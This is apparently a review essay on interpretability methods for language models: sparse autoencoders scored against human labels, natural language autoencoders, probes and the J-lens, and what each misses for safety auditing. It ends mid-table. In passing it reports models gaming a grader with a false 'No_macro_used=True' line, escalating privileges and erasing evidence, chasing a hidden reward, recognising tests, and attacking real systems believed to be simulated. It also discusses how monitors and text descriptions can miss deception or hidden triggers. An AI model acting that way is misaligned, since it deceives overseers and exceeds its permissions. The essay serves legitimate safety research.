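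*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger models can look more alike than they are. On global measures, the similarity expected by chance rises with the number of dimensions in the models' activations. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models therefore have more chances of a lucky match, since two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models allow 2,304. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs, repeating the whole procedure and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After this correction, most of the global convergence disappeared. The models still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

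*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models share a structure of relations, as distinct from exact distances, both locally and globally. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the links behind the global claim join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the global evidence mostly repeats the local result. They also found that correcting the best match across layers can remove a trend by itself. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend in similarity with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

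Agreement about neighbours is modest evidence against the idea that models categorize things in wholly foreign ways, because people wrote the captions and the text that the language models learned from. But it is little evidence about individual features. Pierucci and colleagues point out that models could converge on a distinction that people still can't interpret. For example, two models could both place herons next to egrets because of a regularity that no person has noticed.

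There is good evidence that models use distinctions that ordinary raters lack, but no confirmed example of one that humans cannot understand. The weaker claim is enough for the rest of the argument.

### Choosing a dictionary by its match with human labels

The second premise is partly documented. The papers that introduced C2R and the Route Sparse Autoencoder both cited higher scores from an LLM judge as a reason to prefer their new SAE. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) go further in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* and use human labels to recommend a setting. They define interpretability as how well SAE features align with concepts that people understand, and use existing annotations of photographs to stand in for human judgement.

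One of their two collections contains bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as the colour or pattern of a body part, and the other contains everyday scenes labelled for objects. The researchers trained four types of SAE on the activations of two vision models, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features.

Their matching score looks for features that fire on the photographs with a given attribute and on no others. It uses F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

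$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An SAE may split one human concept between several features, so the researchers score up to three features together. If 100 photographs show a striped belly and a feature fires on 40 of them and nothing else, its F1 is 0.57. If two more features each fire on a different 25 of the remaining photographs, the three together reach 0.95. The researchers average the scores over all the attributes and subtract the score of an untrained SAE, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a match by chance.

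A second score tests whether the matched features respond to the attribute itself. An image generator changes only one attribute of a photograph, for example turning a solid breast into a spotted one. The features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. If the "spotted" features switch on in 60 of 100 edited pairs, the "solid" features switch off in 30, and nothing changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 out of a possible 2.

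The two scores often diverged for large dictionaries. For TopK, a common type of SAE, the match with bird attributes improved up to 2,048 features, while the editing score peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, three of the four types matched the labels about as well or better as their dictionaries grew, but their editing scores eventually declined. Klotz and colleagues concluded that very large dictionaries can be less interpretable and recommended moderate sizes as the best compromise.

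That could be good advice for someone who wants features that behave like the labels. The large dictionaries may have matched some attributes only by coincidence, which the editing test is meant to catch. But they may also have contained finer features. If the SAE split "spotted breast" into separate features for spotted thrushes and spotted sparrows, adding spots to a third species might activate neither. The larger dictionary would then describe the model in more detail and score lower as a result. The results don't show which explanation is right.

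Both scores start from the list of attributes, so features that match no label don't directly lower a dictionary's score. They can lower it indirectly because a dictionary has a limited number of features. If an SAE with 512 features uses 100 of them for model-native concepts outside the list, it has fewer left for the attributes that raise its score. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the quality and level of detail of the annotations limit what their method can measure.

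### The case that training is neutral

An SAE's training rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparse activity, not legibility, and involves no raters or labels. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that nobody can name, as long as the feature helps with reconstruction.

This is a strong objection to the claim that SAEs are built to find only human concepts. But selection still happens later, when researchers decide which type of SAE to publish, how large to make it and which features to examine. Suppose a team trains 20 SAEs, finds that ten reconstruct the activations about equally well and releases the one of those ten with the best explanations. Human judgement has then affected the result even though it played no part in training.

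Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that training always involves assumptions. Anyone who uses an SAE assumes that features are rarely active and that each corresponds to a direction. Anyone who chooses a TopK SAE, which keeps only the strongest activations, also assumes that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. Researchers may make these assumptions because they expect them to be true of models or because they expect the results to be easier to understand. Training could miss a concept that a model encodes weakly but relies on, whether or not the concept is familiar to people.

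Researchers also compare SAEs by reconstruction error, sparsity and performance on practical tasks, and nobody appears to have counted how often legibility decides which SAE they choose. So the premise is true of some influential comparisons, but it is unclear how widely it holds. It would also be true of the models themselves if developers followed Colin and colleagues' suggestion to train vision models on people's judgements of which things are alike.

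### What short labels leave out

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) studied how well human-written labels distinguish SAE features. He reanalysed the largest public collection of these labels, which covers 722 features from two language models. The labels average 2.98 words, and only 235 of them are different. Of the features, 593 (82.1%) share a label with at least one other, and 101 are labelled "plural nouns".

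McCann also measured how well a label identifies a feature. Picking one feature out of 722 takes 9.5 bits, or between nine and ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A label provides 6.65 of those bits on average, which leaves the reader with the equivalent of about seven candidates.

The 82.1% figure doesn't generalize to all SAE features. The 15 most common labels all concern singular and plural or "he" and "she", so the collection seems to concentrate on a small area of grammar, where features are more likely to resemble each other. The collection also pools two models and many layers, and more than half of the repeated labels appear in more than one layer. If several layers have features for plural nouns, giving those features the same label may be correct. McCann acknowledges that some repetition is harmless for this reason.

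Some of what short labels leave out matters. Annotators noted that various "plural nouns" features respond mainly in algebra, in scientific writing or in several languages, and that others make words like "are" and "were" more likely. A pipeline that keeps only the label discards these differences. It loses human knowledge that didn't fit into three words, since people had already noticed the differences and could describe them.

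Detection scores may not reveal the loss. Two features might be active on the same passages, but one registers that a plural noun has appeared while the other makes a plural verb more likely. A judge given the label "plural nouns" would predict the activity of both equally well. McCann proves that features with the same label and the same pattern of activity must get the same detection score.

He proposes testing a label against a feature's closest neighbours. The judge would see one text that activates only the feature and another that activates only a neighbour, and would have to rate the first as the better fit for the label. If "plural nouns" fitted both, the judge would be right about half the time. The test would expose a label that ignores algebra, but it wouldn't separate two features that are always active together and do different things. His other proposal, which would take less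 work, is to divide a detection score by the number of features with the same label. That would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01, even if the other 100 features were copies of the same concept in other layers.

Labels on photographs can be too coarse in the same way. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built image classifiers that make their decisions from SAE features, so they could trace exactly how much each feature contributed. They compared some features with human annotations of object parts. One feature fires on ships' masts, which the annotators had not marked. Another fires on the blaze, the light stripe on some dogs' faces, and a third on minivan windows. In both cases, the annotated parts were larger than the area where the feature fires. If a blaze covers a tenth of an area marked "head", a perfect blaze detector would score only 0.1 on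 Network Dissection's overlap measure.

These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. The concepts also aren't alien to people, since 38 volunteers found the features much easier to interpret than the individual channels of a comparable network. Showing exactly which pixels had activated a feature helped further with simple patterns in the early layers. The rating for a feature that fires on upward-facing curves rose by 2.5 points on a five-point scale. A researcher who had discarded that feature after the first rating would have lost a concept that people understand once they can see where to look.

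### Two dictionaries, two rankings

An invented example shows how choosing by legibility can go wrong. A model sorts photographs of two similar bird species and gets 90% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers have two SAE dictionaries with four features each. They measure legibility by how often raters correctly predict whether a feature will fire, and causal importance by how far the model's accuracy falls when they switch the feature off. For simplicity, the features' effects on accuracy are additive.

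| Feature | Raters' correct predictions | Accuracy lost | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak shape | 95% | 8 points | Yes | Yes |
| Wing bars | 95% | 8 points | Yes | Yes |
| Open sky | 98% | 0 points | Yes | No |
| Branches | 96% | 0 points | Yes | No |
| Fine texture at feather edges | 60% | 16 points | No | Yes |
| A mixture of posture and lighting | 58% | 8 points | No | Yes |

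Dictionary A has an average legibility of 96% and Dictionary B has 77%, so a benchmark based on raters would rank A higher. But the model beats guessing by 40 points, and switching off all of A's features removes only 16 of them, while switching off all of B's removes all 40. Causal coverage, the share of those 40 points that a dictionary accounts for, is therefore 40% for A and 100% for B. Discarding every B feature below 70% legibility wouldn't help, because only beak shape and wing bars would remain.

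Features like "open sky" are realistic. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which SAE features matched interpretable properties of the input but had little effect on what the model computed. A feature can help an SAE reconstruct activations even if later layers hardly use it.

The example shows only that the two rankings can conflict. A third dictionary might contain two features that raters can't predict because they are noise. Switching them off would change nothing, so the dictionary would lose on both measures. Poor legibility therefore doesn't indicate hidden importance. In Kim and colleagues' study, experts could find no coherent pattern in many features that automated scores had passed, so they dismissed them.

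*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares SAEs' interpretability scores with how much steering (changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its features) improves when researchers select the best features for it. The rank correlation was −0.069, where 0 means no relationship. If that held generally, choosing an SAE by legibility would be about as good for this purpose as choosing at random. Researchers would miss the chance to choose a better SAE, but they wouldn't systematically choose worse ones.

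The third premise is stronger for distinctions that raters lack, because raters by definition find these hard to name or predict. Any filter that keeps only what raters recognise will tend to remove them. The available evidence shows this happening to fine or technical distinctions, which longer descriptions, better displays or other raters could recover.

### What would show that it matters for safety

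This is dangerous only if some of the missing distinctions are safety-relevant structure, which helps people predict or change behaviour such as deception. Pierucci and colleagues argue that some could be. Safety tests look for behaviour people have already thought of, such as deception, power-seeking or awareness of being tested. But a model's action might depend on an internal variable that combines oversight, available tools and uncertainty in a way that fits none of these categories. They use the term "construct completeness" for the question of whether the list of things to test for is complete.

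Pierucci and colleagues take their most concrete illustration from Anthropic's 2026 investigation of incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems after being told they were in a simulation. One model's written reasoning repeatedly described the situation as a simulation, but making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks. This shows that a readable account of a model's reasoning can be a poor guide to what drives its actions, though Pierucci and colleagues say it is not evidence of a concept beyond human understanding.

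For stronger evidence, researchers would need to take a feature that scores badly on legibility and show that changing it alters a harmful behaviour more than changing random directions by the same amount does. They would need to confirm the result on data they hadn't used to find the feature, and show that legible features couldn't do the same job. For example, if a monitor that reads only legible features catches 80 of 100 deceptive answers, and adding the illegible ones raises that to 95 with no more false alarms, the illegible features give the monitor useful information that it didn't get from the legible ones. Similar experiments exist for some behaviours, but they mostly test whether readable descriptions are sufficient and don't establish that the missing information can't be expressed in human concepts.

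A model can behave in ways that people define as dangerous without using human concepts to do so. A sceptic could object that deception, sabotage and hidden goals are human concepts, so a model that represents them should have features that people can recognise. But a network may detect pneumonia from marks left by a scanner, and a model could likewise deceive users whenever some combination of conditions holds, without representing anything that corresponds neatly to "deception".

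The objection still reduces the problem considerably. If people can recognise deceptive answers, they can label some and train a probe to detect the internal state that precedes them, even if the direction the probe finds makes no sense to anyone. This method works less well for dangers that nobody has thought of, because there are no examples to label. Even then, researchers could search for features that strongly affect a model's actions and investigate the ones they can't explain.

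A broader reply is that a feature without a name isn't hidden, because researchers can number it, record when it is active and measure what happens when they change it without knowing what it means. Pierucci and colleagues themselves separate designating a representation from interpreting it. In the invented example, researchers could discover that feather-edge texture accounts for 16 points of accuracy before anyone had described it.

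They could do so only with Dictionary B, because a team that had chosen A for its legibility would have no such feature to switch off. That team could notice that A's features account for just 40% of the model's performance only if it measured causal coverage as well as asking raters.

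## Tests of whether readable descriptions carry safety-relevant information

Researchers can study an SAE feature even if nobody can describe it. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, instead turns a model's activations directly into a few sentences of English, so anyone who relies on those sentences misses whatever they leave out. Seeing how well the sentences help people audit models is therefore a good test of whether readable descriptions can capture safety-relevant structure.

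### From activations to English and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built the tool at Anthropic from two copies of the language model under study. The researchers prompt the first copy, the verbaliser, to describe a vector, and replace one token of the prompt with the model's activation at one layer for one token of some text. The verbaliser then writes four or five short snippets. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the snippets and outputs an estimate of the original activation.

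Training rewards the verbaliser and reconstructor for reproducing activations closely, and it uses no labelled activations. When a description leads to a close reconstruction, reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write similar ones, while the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activation more accurately from the same text.

Nothing in this process requires English. The two copies could end up using a code in which "purple seven" stands for Arabic script, and the reconstructions would be just as good. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

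The researchers guard against this with a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages of text and list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbaliser to write Claude's summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about which features a model would use.

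The other safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from this style. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain, it compares the verbaliser's probabilities for the next token with those it had after the warm start. In outline, the verbaliser's reward is

$$-\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction, $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the verbaliser's probabilities now and after the warm start, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A private code might bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$, but the verbaliser could lose more through the second term than it gained through the first.

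Unlike an SAE, the verbaliser has legibility built into its training. It starts from summaries in readable English, and the penalty keeps it close to them. But the penalty preserves their style without rewarding clarity, and the quality of the writing fell steadily over training.

### How much of an activation the text recovers

Researchers usually score these autoencoders by the fraction of variance explained:

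$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many activations. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start alone typically gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the autoencoders' scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

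The score doesn't support treating the missing 20% to 40% as the part of a model's thinking that English can't express. The descriptions are limited to about 500 tokens, the score kept rising with more training, and some of the remaining variation may be noise that later layers ignore.

The variation a description recovers may not include what an auditor needs. Suppose 70% of the variation reflects the last word and the general topic, and 1% reflects whether the model is treating the conversation as a test. A description of the word and the topic scores 0.70. Adding an accurate statement about the test raises the score only to 0.71, even though that statement may contain the one fact the auditor wants.

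Some evidence suggests that real scores are lopsided in this way. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained an autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and it scored 0.70. When they repeated the training with only the last snippet of each of Claude's summaries, which describes the very end of the passage, it still scored 0.67.

### What the descriptions revealed about Claude

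Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the first plausible clue. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with the answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. This strongly corroborates the descriptions, because they had led the researchers to a prediction about something outside the model that could easily have been false.

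In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. To check this, the researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and the model's own result influenced the answer more than the tool's did. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

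Motives are harder to check because a model's recorded actions don't establish its reasons. Claude Mythos Preview, instructed to complete a task without using macros, used one anyway and included the line "No_macro_used=True". Descriptions of its activations presented this as a trick to mislead a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions an early version of the same model that devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

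Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a claim of this kind in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a description of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two results to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. The model evidently acts on something close to what "reward" refers to. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it in the public version of the model.

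The most important use of readable descriptions so far is to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a language model check whether any description referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model had never mentioned a test.

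As a control, the researchers applied the same procedure to 50 transcripts of real programming work. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. Two in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence. The researchers also checked whether the rate changed as expected. Adding a direction associated with tests to the model's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations.

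The method also misses cases. In a test of whether the model will blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the descriptions flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own words did. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the model's remark about a test didn't mention a test.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can identify an activation without explaining what it does. They imagine a description with two parts. The first is a list of words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is a claim that the model is choosing to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part does not make the reconstruction worse, and replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, may make it only slightly worse. When the second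 part does affect the reconstruction, the verbaliser scores better if that part brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation, whether or not the claim is true.

Zhang and Turner's main experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct well even when its descriptions are inaccurate. For one autoencoder's warm start, they asked Claude to write false statements related to each passage. After full training, this autoencoder's reconstruction score was 0.68, almost as high as the normal one's 0.70. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 judged only 0.7% of the claims in its descriptions plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal autoencoder. The normal autoencoder's share had itself fallen from 21% after the warm start, even as its reconstructions improved.

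These were small autoencoders with little training data, and Anthropic's are much more accurate. According to Zhang and Turner, 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about a passage's theme were correct, as were 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details. It was more accurate than the small autoencoders even though its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61.

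A description with false statements may still support a good reconstruction if the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true words. Claude usually quoted the end of the passage correctly even when it was trying to write falsehoods. The verbaliser's false statements might also vary with the passage in ways that the reconstructor learns to use and people don't notice. Research on subliminal learning has found a similar effect, in which a model can pass on a trait through data that looks unrelated to it. For example, a model told to prefer a certain animal may also favour certain numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers can pick up the preference.

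Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which makes a code based on exact wording unlikely. But a subtler pattern could survive translation. For example, if the verbaliser tended to mention Portuguese fishing villages when a passage was about textiles, the French version would mention them too.

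The descriptions do depend on what is in an activation. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, combined the activations of single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The resulting numbers didn't come from any text, so the verbaliser couldn't have been summarising a passage. At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of its descriptions named the expected word, such as "queen", and they almost never mentioned the subtracted one. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what an activation stands for. It doesn't show what the model then does with the activation, which is the part that Šekrst and Geld doubt.

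They apply the objection to evaluation awareness as well. The experiments show that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but it could be a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting. Steering and rewriting could change such a representation in the same way as a belief about being tested. One way to separate the two would be to use prompts that look artificial but that the model has good reason to think are genuine, such as a student's exam question pasted into a chat.

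Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking important findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is most useful in the cases where auditors need it least. Researchers can search training data for mistranslated prompts, but nobody has a record of a real model's hidden goals to compare with the descriptions. Šekrst and Geld propose that auditors separate the words that identify a state from the claims about its role, and treat those claims as hypotheses until an intervention supports them. An auditor could edit a claim, as in the "reward" experiment, and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

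### True accounts against close false ones

An auditor often has to decide between two similar accounts of what a model is doing. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a short proof that no reconstruction score can guarantee that the descriptions will help. Let $V$ be the verbaliser, $R$ the reconstructor, and $\sigma$ a rule that exchanges texts one for one, for example by swapping "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur. If the verbaliser applies the rule to everything it writes and the reconstructor undoes it before reading, then

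$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

The reconstructions and any score based on them are the same as before. But a person who takes the text at face value now believes the conversation was about copyright when it was about trademarks.

The proof shows only what is possible, so Denamganaï also tested trained autoencoders on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using just under 100 real conversations. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as what the user had asked for, and up to eight false versions that each changed one or two facts. In one, a story about shifting between realities became a story about time travel. Another language model then read the autoencoder's description of a single activation near the end of the conversation and had to pick out the true account.

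A judge can sometimes spot an altered account without any evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions from the wrong conversations. The gain from the evidence is

$$g = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

where $A$ is the average share of rivals that the true account beats when the judge has the right description, and $A_0$ is the share when it has the wrong one. For Qwen, these were 0.615 and 0.563. The description therefore closed 0.052 of a possible 0.437, a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. When the judge read the transcript of the conversation instead, the gain was between 92% and 100%.

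The same descriptions were much better at showing which conversation they came from. When the false accounts were true accounts of other conversations, most of the methods that read Qwen's descriptions or activations had gains of 58% to 74%. A description can therefore be good enough to distinguish a conversation from others but too vague or inaccurate to establish what happened in it.

The contrast with the transcript is partly due to the test's design. Denamganaï kept a rival account only if a language model that had read the transcript preferred the true one, so another model reading the same transcript was likely to do well. People can also find out what a user asked for without an autoencoder. The test matters because it is easier than an auditor's real task, in which no transcript can settle the answer.

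### When a probe finds what the text leaves out

Denamganaï's second experiment comes closer to that task. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option D. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it matched the answer the model would have given anyway. In both cases the transcript contains a hint naming a letter and the model choosing that letter, so telling them apart requires a separate run without the hint.

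A probe trained on labelled examples could often detect from a single activation whether the hint had caused the answer. Its AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen on two sets of questions, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. But the probe may have relied partly on a shortcut. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, and hints that agreed with the model usually pointed to the right one, so a probe could score well by detecting whether the model's answer was right. This shortcut doesn't work on questions that Qwen got wrong even without a hint. On those questions in the first set, the probe's AUC was 0.84, though the sample was small and the true value could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.96.

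Judges and programs that read the descriptions recovered very little of this. No method gained more than 8%, and none of the descriptions for either model mentioned a hint. They covered the question, its topic and that an answer was due.

The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples to answer one question, while the verbaliser describes an activation without being given the question. Denamganaï also used the token position where a probe on Qwen had worked best, so a description of another token might have mentioned the hint. Still, an auditor who relied on these descriptions would have missed a cause that the probe could detect in the same activation.

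### English, the training or the single activation

English can express the explanation needed in the hint experiment, "the model chose D because of the professor's remark", so the language isn't the obstacle. Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions can convey things a model fails to report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and essays by English learners, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the period of the book or the essayist's native language. They worded each question in 32 ways, and for almost all of them the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so this advantage may be limited to weaker models.

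A private code between the verbaliser and the reconstructor isn't the main obstacle either. Denamganaï replaced Qwen's reconstructor with Gemma's, which had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser, and it distinguished true accounts from false ones about as well as Qwen's had. When the swap was reversed, Gemma's own reconstructor did 12 points better than Qwen's, but only when the true accounts kept their original wording. Both models' descriptions were poor at separating true accounts from false ones, whichever reconstructor was used.

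The case against the training is stronger. It rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help rebuild one activation, with no extra reward for ruling out a similar but false account. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several abilities during training, and all improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became less likely to show when a book was written or to mention a sensible method for a maths problem, even as the reconstructions kept improving. They suggest that details more useful for reconstruction may displace this information.

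They also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones, as judged by a language model. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate and did little harm to most other abilities when used briefly at the end of training, but it made the descriptions vague and full of hedges when used throughout a long training run. A verbaliser can avoid false claims by making hardly any that a judge could check, so rewarding accuracy alone may produce text that is true but of little use. Denamganaï proposes rewarding descriptions that favour a true account over close alternatives, which would penalise vagueness as well as error.

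Reading one activation at a time is probably part of the problem too. In the experiment with false accounts of conversations, a simple probe on Qwen's activations gained only 17%, and about 5% after Denamganaï reworded the true accounts. A single activation near the end of a conversation may not hold the details in an accessible form, in which case a description of it can't be expected to include them. The choice of layer also matters. In an audit of a model with a planted hidden objective, descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned the objective, while those from a later layer didn't.

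Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once, along with a summary of earlier positions. This helped with several tasks, but not with their own test of whether a misleading hint had caused an answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe is evidence against that, at least for the two models in that study. A probe on the activations from Bazzani and Mossing's test would show whether those activations lacked the information or the verbaliser failed to report it.

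### Legible features and useful features

Researchers can make a similar comparison with SAEs by checking whether the features that people understand best are also the most useful. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* found no relationship between an SAE's interpretability and how much steering improves when its best features are selected. Before that selection, interpretability was weakly correlated with steering performance, with a rank correlation of 0.298 across 90 SAEs. This means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs is better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

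Menon and colleagues found that changing a recognisable feature may not affect what a model does, which helps to explain why the connection is weak. They trained small models on artificial languages with known rules, such as sequences of matching brackets and sentences from a simple English grammar, and then trained SAEs on the models' activations. These models are far simpler than Claude, so the experiments can't show how often changing a recognisable feature has no effect in practice.

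In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAEs with ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Probes on the full activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests they hadn't seen in training. Probes using a single SAE feature did much worse. Probes using about 20 features fit the training data well but were clearly less reliable on new kinds of requests. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on new requests, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

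Harmful intent is a familiar concept that people can label, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the SAEs' poor results. The loss could come from the assumption that only a few features are active at once, or from training data with too few relevant requests. Further training on chat data closed about half of the gap. The comparison shows that a dictionary of mostly readable features can miss safety-relevant information, but it doesn't show that readability is the reason.

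The audit of the model with a hidden objective gave a similar result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders helped an automated auditor, but SAEs didn't reliably help. With SAEs, the auditor found features for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. A sentence can state how several observations are connected, while an auditor with a list of separate features has to work that out.

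### What a model can put into words

Models may also differ from people's expectations in how much of their own activity they can report. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), looked for the part of a model's activity that is ready to be put into words. Their method, the J-lens, estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the final layer at the same token and later ones. As Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, explain, it averages this effect over many texts:

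$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation at the final layer for the same token or a later one. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ gives its typical effect on the final layer, and the model's output step converts that into a ranking of tokens, with the ones the model is poised to use at the top.

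Gurnee and colleagues found that the model can report the contents of this part of its activity, hold them in mind on request and use them as intermediate steps in silent reasoning. They compare this part to the global workspace described in a theory of how information becomes consciously accessible in the human brain. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place this part in a band of intermediate layers.

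Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes one experiment in which an intervention disrupted a model's ability to report that it was dealing with Spanish and to reason about that fact, but not its automatic processing of the language. The model seems to have two routes for using the same fact, only one of which lets it report the fact.

A single-token readout can also miss much of what is on the reportable route. For a passage about black holes, the J-lens may show only "black". Gong and colleagues extended the method to phrases by generating candidates from these tokens and comparing each one with the activation. They gave a model two similar puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction, and it answered both with "Noor is the youngest". The extended method ranked "youngest person" highly for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" highly for the other. An auditor who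 read only the answers could not have told that the model had represented the contradiction.

Natural language autoencoders can recover some of this unspoken content. Denamganaï cites work by Blank and colleagues, who asked a model to complete sentences such as one about the chemical symbol of the element with atomic number 26. The answer is "Fe", and the unstated step is "iron". The autoencoders' descriptions often included the unstated step, but nearly every one also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

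The Spanish experiment suggests that a model's hidden information need not consist of unfamiliar concepts. Spanish is a familiar concept, yet the model could use it by a route that its reports didn't reflect. Nobody knows whether a verbaliser can read that route. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the concern that some safety-relevant information may be similar, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor, which a model may act on without being able to describe. Methods that read the activations directly might still detect the trigger, and people could then understand it.

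## Ways of scoring that do not rest on one group's concepts

Readable descriptions can leave out things that matter, and people can disagree about what they include. Researchers can respond by keeping human raters but no longer merging their answers into a single standard, or by testing explanations against the model's behaviour.

### Scores for each group of raters

Suppose a school uses a model to hide hostile messages in an online chat. One of the model's features, labelled "hostile messages", fires equally strongly on 100 of 1,000 messages. Fifty contain insults, and the other 50 are curt one-word replies with a full stop, such as "Fine." Twenty teachers and ten pupils decide which messages are hostile. They all judge the insults hostile, but only the pupils judge the curt replies hostile.

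A second feature with the same label fires on the insults and on 50 timetable notices, which nobody counts as hostile. The table gives the correlation between each feature's activations and the raters' answers.

| Answers used | Insults and curt replies | Insults and timetable notices |
|---|---|---|
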